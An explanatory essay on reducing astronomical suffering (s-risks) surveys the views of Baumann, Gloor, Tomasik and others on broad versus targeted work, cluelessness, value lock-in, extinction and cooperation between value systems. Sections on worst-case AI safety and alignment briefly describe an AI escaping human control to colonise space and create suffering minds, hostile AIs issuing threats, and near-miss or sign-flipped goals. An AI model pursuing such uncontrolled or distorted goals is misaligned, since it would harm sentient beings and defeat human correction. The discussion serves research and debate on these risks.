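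Worst-case AI safety is research aimed specifically at preventing AI from causing astronomical suffering. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something it did not originally care about, in the hope that anyone who threatens the AI will target this goal instead. If they then carry out the threat, the harm falls on something unimportant. Baumann finds the idea particularly promising, but it would do nothing about suffering that arises from indifference rather than threats.

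Baumann sees "a strong case for capacity building as a main priority". Because we know so little about the future, perhaps the most important task is to make compassionate people better able to act later. This includes recruiting people, but he warns against simply trying to convince as many people as possible. A movement also needs knowledge, healthy norms, useful contacts and enough stability to survive.

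### The funding objection

The EA Forum article reports two reasons that Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, gives for favouring targeted work. One is that the historical examples are misleading. Most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century, so people today can target real dangers that nobody in 1500 could have identified. This argument applies less to s-risks, because digital minds and space colonisation are still largely hypothetical. Someone who studies them is closer to Tomasik's altruist in 1800 than to someone trying to prevent nuclear war.

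Ord's other reason is that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding. If each doubling of a field's budget achieves about the same amount, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already there. A field with 10,000 times the funding would have to be 10,000 times as important for the next dollar to do as much good.

This is a serious problem for Baumann's political proposals, since many well-funded organisations already promote democracy and civil debate. It applies much less to advocacy for digital minds or suffering-focused ethics. In 2017, Baumann advised advocates to choose neglected values for this reason, so his view is easiest to defend against the objection when few others do the same broad work.

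### Can anyone know that the work helps?

A more radical objection applies to both broad and targeted work. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that nobody is currently justified in preferring any action to another on the basis of its total consequences for everyone. His premise is that such a preference requires some reason to think an ideal reasoner would expect the action to have better consequences overall. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason and should not force ourselves to guess. He argues that our picture is that coarse, because we can imagine many outcomes only vaguely and have not thought of others at all.

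Baumann does not claim that good and bad effects are equally likely. If two actions were exactly tied, any small piece of evidence would break the tie. But suppose the difference between them could be anywhere from −100 to +120, depending on assumptions we have no principled way to choose between. Evidence worth one point would move the range to −99 to +121, and we still couldn't tell which action is better.

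In an earlier essay, *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, DiGiovanni applies this to Tomasik's altruist. Promoting peace in 1800 may well have helped people on Earth over the next two centuries, he says, but that is weak evidence about a future that superintelligent AI and space colonisation may shape. He also rejects capacity building as a solution. A larger movement could draw attention to dangerous ideas, and even saving money could lead others to save money they should have spent on something urgent.

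Baumann discussed a simpler version of this worry in a March 2023 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*. He accepted that influencing the distant future is difficult but denied that every action is "50-50" between helping and harming. He gave the example of Enlightenment philosophers who promoted democracy and the rule of law and had good reason to expect their ideas to help. He saw backlash as perhaps the largest risk and said that research on artificial sentience could make sentient artificial minds easier to create. He again recommended capacity building, which includes research into which actions help.

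These examples do not answer DiGiovanni, whose argument does not assume even odds. They are also less clear than they seem if we measure total suffering, because the centuries after the Enlightenment brought factory farming. Baumann said in the same interview that medieval technology could not have supported it on its present scale. He also said that Jesus's contemporaries could not have known which preacher's ideas would prevail. Still, his examples show that people can sometimes foresee the direct effects of spreading an idea, which is useful to anyone who does not insist on judging all of its consequences.

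Vinding defends this more modest standard. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he doubts that we are completely clueless but asks what would follow if we were. In the preceding essay, he imagines someone who gives 95% of her credence to a view that counts all consequences and 5% to one that counts only those we can realistically assess. If the first view provides no guidance, she can follow the second. Under one of his illustrative models, 99% of the value she can influence lies in the next 700 years. The drawback is that the astronomical numbers behind the case for s-risks no longer matter much.

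In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition that drew 76 essays critiquing DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Vinding shared second place with an essay arguing that one action can be preferable to another by degrees. He proposed calculating the degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two actions' expected value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one action's value lies between −4 and 10 and the other's between −5 and 5, the first is preferable to degree 3/12, or 0.25. Vinding suggested that research and flexible resources might score well on this measure, which would support Baumann's emphasis on capacity building.

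One judge objected that the limits of these ranges are too vague for the formula to guide anyone. The three judges, who included DiGiovanni, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, so the dispute remains open. But it gives Baumann no reason to move from broad to targeted work. DiGiovanni argues that attempts to prevent one specific catastrophe face the same problem.

### Lock-in and short AI timelines

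Broad work usually takes a long time to have an effect, so its value depends on how much time is left. Baumann raises this in a note to his 2021 list, asking whether we need to expand the moral circle now or can leave the task to our successors. The answer depends on whether we expect a pivotal event soon, such as a lock-in of values, after which values would stop changing.

Lock-in makes early influence more valuable. Suppose that values keep drifting and the effect of an advocacy campaign halves every century. After a thousand years, less than a thousandth of the effect remains. But if values lock in while the effect is still strong, it could last as long as civilisation does. A campaign that changes minds only after the lock-in achieves almost nothing in the long term.

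If AI timelines are short, such a deadline could be near. A community that doubles every five years grows sixteenfold in twenty years but only by about half in three. Baumann's 2017 essay on AI scenarios implies that short timelines would favour technical work, since safety research would be more neglected if advanced AI arrived unexpectedly early. He also wrote there that uncontrolled AI would make spreading values futile, in which case his third assumption about advocacy would fail.

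Baumann published his views on timing when AI was much less capable. On the 2023 podcast he thought AI systems were rather unlikely to become sentient within 20 or 30 years if progress continued at the same pace. Steady improvement since then fits his expectation of gradual change. His 2017 prediction that AI would surpass humans in one domain after another fits less well with single models that can program, write and prove theorems. The speed of progress also makes relatively long timelines harder to defend.

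Someone unsure about timelines can still compare slow and fast work. Suppose that building a movement would achieve 10 units of good if there are at least twenty years before lock-in and nothing otherwise, while advising AI developers now would achieve 4 units either way. Building the movement is better only if the chance of having at least twenty years is above 40%. Some capacity building is also fast. Expertise and trusted contacts inside AI companies could be useful within a few years, whereas recruiting students who will become influential in middle age helps only if people are still making the important decisions decades from now.

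## Cooperation with other value systems, and the disputes over extinction and AI

Many people who work on the long-term future want a flourishing civilisation above all, so they try to prevent human extinction. People with suffering-focused values often doubt that this helps. In *Common ground for longtermists* (2020), Baumann writes that the dispute has sometimes caused tension among effective altruists, and he worries that groups who discuss only their differences will miss projects that suit both sides. He therefore asks what would make the future better if civilisation survives, which people can work on without first agreeing on how valuable survival is.

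He names four priorities that nearly all longtermists could share:

- Better values. Most longtermists want people to be impartially altruistic and to care about all sentient beings, including future ones. These views are still uncommon in wider society.
- Compromise instead of conflict. A war between great powers would make both extinction and s-risks more likely. New technology, such as cultured meat, can make compromise easier.
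- Foresight and prudence. Careful moral reflection should guide the future, rather than blind economic forces or Darwinian competition. This includes precautions with advanced AI and space colonisation, and research on which causes to prioritize.
- Better politics. A stable global dictatorship may become possible, and it would be especially dangerous under a malevolent leader.

This agreement has limits. Baumann admits that longtermists do not fully agree on which values are better, and that political reform may not be tractable. Two people can both support careful reflection while one hopes it will favor filling the galaxies with happy people and the other hopes it will favor leaving them empty. But both lose if a dictator or an arms race determines the outcome before that reflection takes place.

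Baumann also says that preventing extinction is not "uncooperative", since people with many different values want it. Someone can prioritise reducing suffering and still value humanity's survival for other reasons. He adds that efforts to prevent nuclear war may make politics more stable, and that humans might colonise space more humanely than aliens who would otherwise take our place. The point about aliens holds only if they exist and have worse values than ours. The essay is consistent with Baumann's later remark that existential risk versus s-risk may be a false dichotomy.

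### Does preventing extinction increase suffering?

Gloor tries to answer the question Baumann leaves aside. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, he argues that people with downside-focused values stand to lose more from space colonisation than they gain. If humans go extinct, they will not spread suffering through space. They will also be unable to rescue anyone who suffers elsewhere, but he thinks this loss is probably small because the universe looks empty.

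Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war does not necessarily increase suffering, because most such catastrophes would leave survivors. Gloor estimates that about 80–93% of large-scale catastrophes would only delay space colonisation. Survivors would still have domesticated crops and animals and already-mined metals, and their economy could grow slowly without fossil fuels. Even a delay of thousands of years would matter little, because galaxies last for billions. It matters more whether the civilisation that eventually reached space would be better or worse than ours. Gloor thinks it would more likely be worse, perhaps because of harsher values or a less stable political situation.

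The comparison is close in a simple model. Let S be the expected suffering from our civilisation without a catastrophe, and R the expected suffering from one that has recovered. If a fraction d of catastrophes allow recovery, a catastrophe changes expected future suffering from S to d × R. Preventing it therefore reduces suffering if R is greater than S/d. With Gloor's estimates for d, the recovered civilisation would need to cause only about 8% to 25% more suffering than ours. The model leaves out the suffering caused by the catastrophe itself.

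Gloor tentatively concludes that the benefits are too small and that preventing these catastrophes is unpromising, and possibly harmful, on downside-focused views. Judging by the model, a modest change in his assumptions would reverse the sign of the effect. He also writes that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make colonisation 10–20% more likely. This figure is roughly right only if such a catastrophe is otherwise almost certain. If its probability were 20%, the increase would be about 1–4%. In the comments on his essay, he says this is the part he feels least knowledgeable about.

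Baumann is firmer that downside-focused altruists "should not increase extinction risks". Most people want humanity to continue, and he thinks morality includes respect for their goals as well as concern for suffering. He imagines two altruists with identical values, one of whom becomes pessimistic about the future after reading new arguments. If disagreements like this justified sabotage, even people who shared all their values would have reason to fight each other. Gloor instead sees preventing extinction as a possible part of a fair compromise, in which suffering reducers would receive support for their own priorities in return.

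### Can we leave the decision to our descendants?

Some effective altruists argue that anyone who is unsure about suffering-focused ethics should prevent extinction first. They reason that our descendants will know more than we do and can still decide not to colonise space if they conclude that suffering matters most. Extinction would take that choice away. On this argument, even a credence of 1–20% in upside-focused views could make survival the top priority.

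Gloor replies that the choice is valuable only if thoughtful people are able to make it. A civilisation run by careful altruists would already have avoided most bad futures. Suffering reducers worry about futures in which things go wrong before anyone has reflected, and nobody can reverse them afterwards. If, for illustration, careful altruists end up in control in 30% of the futures in which humanity survives, keeping the option open helps only in those futures, where the danger is smallest.

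Baumann accepts that survival has some option value. Our descendants may discover facts that change how we should think about suffering, and some risks will remain even after long reflection. He thinks the argument is highly relevant for someone who gives reasonably large credence to upside-focused views. But that person could also improve the quality of the future, which may matter at least as much on upside-focused views and is a safer choice for someone unsure about ethics. This supports his decision to look for common ground in what happens if we survive.

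### AI alignment and near misses

Extinction caused by AI is different because the AI would remain. Gloor expects an AI outside human control to colonise space in search of resources. It might create suffering minds whenever they were even slightly useful to it, for example as parts of larger programs or in simulations of evolution. AI alignment, which aims to make AI act according to human values, could prevent much of this. An AI that cared about suffering would accept somewhat less efficient programs to avoid it.

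But alignment research also makes it more likely that an AI's goals will be almost right, and such a near miss could be worse than complete failure. For instance, people might give an AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, or a hostile AI might threaten the beings that an aligned one cares about. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to these dangers, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. He favours systems that people can still correct, and he advises against trying to specify human values completely in early designs. He also strongly recommends work on AI policy, since a race between developers would encourage carelessness.

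Tomasik is less sure that alignment helps. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he imagines an AI that represents human values perfectly but minimises what it should maximise because of a single wrong sign. He calls this a toy example, but people do make similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm. In Tomasik's slightly more realistic example, an AI tries to fill space with happy minds but misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness.

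Without any alignment research, near misses would be very unlikely, because AI would pursue goals unrelated to ours. They also would not happen if the research succeeded perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

Tomasik also gives a calculation that is awkward for anyone who promotes concern for suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, values that oppose suffering can prevent at most that millionth. If an AI with the sign error would create the maximum, a more than one-in-a-million chance of the error would outweigh everything these values could achieve. The calculation resembles the wagers that Baumann distrusts, and Tomasik himself calls it simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall.

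The example of unhappy minds challenges Baumann's first shared priority more directly. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. An AI taught to value cows might create many more minds, and more suffering if it failed to make them happy. But Tomasik notes that an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst agony, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to. He is unsure which would cause more suffering in total.

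Baumann thinks research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research. Such research is part of the worst-case AI safety work he also recommends. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists it among the most robust targeted ways to reduce s-risks.

### Two reasons to compromise

Someone might choose work that other value systems support because she is unsure which values are right, or because she wants to cooperate with people who disagree, even if she is certain of her own values. Gloor develops both reasons, while Baumann argues mainly from cooperation.

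The example below illustrates the difference. It scores two options by how good they are on each view, and the last column is for someone with 60% credence in the suffering-focused view and 40% in the upside-focused one.

| Option | Suffering-focused score | Upside-focused score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −8 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 |
| Y | +8 | +6 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 |

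X is better for someone certain of the suffering-focused view. If a point on each scale is worth the same, Y is better for anyone whose credence in that view is below 87.5%. With 60% credence in the suffering-focused view and 40% in the upside-focused view, Y is still better as long as an upside-focused point is worth more than about a fifth of a suffering-focused one.

The assumption is harder to defend when the stakes are astronomical. If an upside-focused view assigns enormous value to filling the galaxies with happy people, its scores may overwhelm all others even if it is given low credence. Gloor objects that adding up expected value this way would leave downside-focused views with virtually no weight. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credibility and the delegates negotiate. A view then doesn't win just because it assigns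 the largest values, but someone still has to guess what the delegates would agree to.

Cooperation does not require a common scale. Suppose one person is certain of the suffering-focused view and another of the upside-focused view. If the first chooses Y over X, she gives up 2 points by her own standards and the other gains 14 by his. She benefits overall if he does something in return worth more than 2 points to her. Neither has to doubt their values, but she needs some reason to expect that he will return the favour.

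### When compromise pays

Tomasik gives such reasons in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He recommends helping people with other values when it requires little sacrifice, and forgoing small benefits when pursuing them would seriously harm what those people care about. He recommends stopping if they take advantage of this.

In his example, two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at a fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings 10 new members to each club, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings 15 to that club alone. Each club considers the other harmful and subtracts half a point for every member its rival gains. The table gives the Emacs club's result first.

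| | Vi club helps organise | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the other club does, each club gains 10 points by working on its own booth. But if both do so, each ends up with 7.5 points instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and organising the fair corresponds to Baumann's common ground. An altruist who simply picks the most cost-effective option by her own values would always work on the booth.

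The clubs have more reason to help if the fair is held every year, because each can respond to what the other did last time. Tomasik adds that people feel gratitude, that a reputation for fairness is useful, and that every act of cooperation slightly strengthens the norm. He advises against cheating in secret, because being caught once could ruin a reputation. Uncertainty about one's own values strengthens his case for cooperation a little, but he says the case holds without that uncertainty.

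Compromise can also be better than a fight that only one side can win. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild. Each side has a 50% chance of taking complete control, which it values at 100, so each expects 50 from fighting. They could instead agree to remove many of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the ecologists care little about, while preserving every species in some form. If each side values this deal at 60, both do better than by fighting.

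A side with more than a 60% chance of winning would refuse those terms. Tomasik accepts that bargains reflect power, so a small movement can expect only a small share. He would not settle too early on behalf of wild animals, because he thinks the movement to help them could grow. Compromise can also fail when one side values half the resources at much less than half the value of the whole. If the value of a giant happy brain grew with the square of its size, half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value, and someone who wanted such a brain would rather gamble on getting everything.

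Tomasik proposes that suffering reducers accept other people's ambitions to colonise space if those people work harder to prevent the suffering that could result, and concentrate on making colonisation more humane rather than more likely. This is close to Baumann's common ground, though nobody can yet enforce such an agreement. The losers of a race to build the first very powerful AI may also have no later chance to respond.

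### Is moral advocacy a zero-sum game?

Spreading one's own values could undermine this kind of cooperation. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. In Baumann's summary of the objection, one group's advocacy leads others to promote opposing values, and the efforts cancel out. Tomasik cites a similar observation by Toby Ord that charities for and against gun control could agree to withdraw equal amounts from their campaigns and give the money to a cause they both support.

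Baumann replies that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare, and most people lose little if a selfish person becomes an effective altruist. Good advocacy also gives people arguments that help them work out what they believe, even if they end up disagreeing. In politics, groups openly promote their own values and then negotiate in parliament, which works to some extent. He adds that defecting can be rational in a zero-sum game, but cooperation is plausibly better when people meet repeatedly.

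His reply works well for general altruism and concern for animals. It is weaker for suffering-focused ethics, which competes with upside-focused views for the same small group of altruists. If one of them switches sides, one group gains a researcher or donor and the other loses one, even though the groups agree on many other things. The switch may still be worthwhile if good arguments caused it. Tomasik distinguishes persuasion that the listener would welcome, such as evidence and clear thought experiments, from underhanded methods such as deceptive images. Two groups that use underhanded methods would both gain from stopping. Honest argument may improve the debate even if neither group gains supporters.

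### How far to cooperate

In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, Vinding (2020) gives suffering reducers another reason to cooperate with others. He thinks the most worrying s-risks may be those in which someone causes suffering on purpose, and that most of these would arise from conflict or hatred. Needlessly hostile activists could make their own values a target for revenge. They would also lose potential allies, since most people would support preventing intense suffering if it required almost no sacrifice from them.

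He recognises that altruists can cooperate too much as well as too little. To prove their commitment, people attack those who disagree with them slightly, but they also give in because they want to conform or fear confrontation. Vinding sees good reason to stop cooperating with aggressive opponents, and he does not want compromise to stop anyone from defending victims of extreme suffering. Tomasik gives the example of Barack Obama, who he thinks repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and received nothing in return. Negotiating and checking that others keep their promises may also take more time than a small bargain is worth.

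Common ground is also easier to agree on in principle than to measure. Nobody can observe the probability of an s-risk, so groups that want to work together need goals they can track, such as less political polarisation or stronger safeguards against sadistic leaders. These are substitutes for the real aim of reducing s-risks, and progress on them may not advance it. For example, a campaign could reduce polarisation by uniting everyone around indifference to animals.

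### Where Baumann, Gloor and Tomasik differ

On extinction, the three differ mostly in emphasis. Baumann leaves the question aside, Gloor finds a weak case against prioritising extinction prevention, and Tomasik has serious reservations about space colonisation. But none wants to obstruct people trying to save humanity, and all three would rather improve the future than prevent it.

Gloor's and Tomasik's reasons for compromise lead to different advice when the other side is weak. On Gloor's reasoning, someone unsure of her values should give weight to a plausible moral view even if its supporters have nothing to offer her. Tomasik's bargains would give those supporters little, because they have little power. Baumann's appeal to common ground does not settle this case, since he is writing for longtermists who can already help one another.

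The clearest substantive disagreement is about AI. Baumann treats AI safety and better values as common ground. Gloor thinks alignment is probably good if researchers guard against near misses. Tomasik doubts whether people should try to write concern for suffering into an AI's goals. He is more confident about encouraging that concern in the people who study these risks, which is close to Baumann's proposal to shape the values of those who build the technology.
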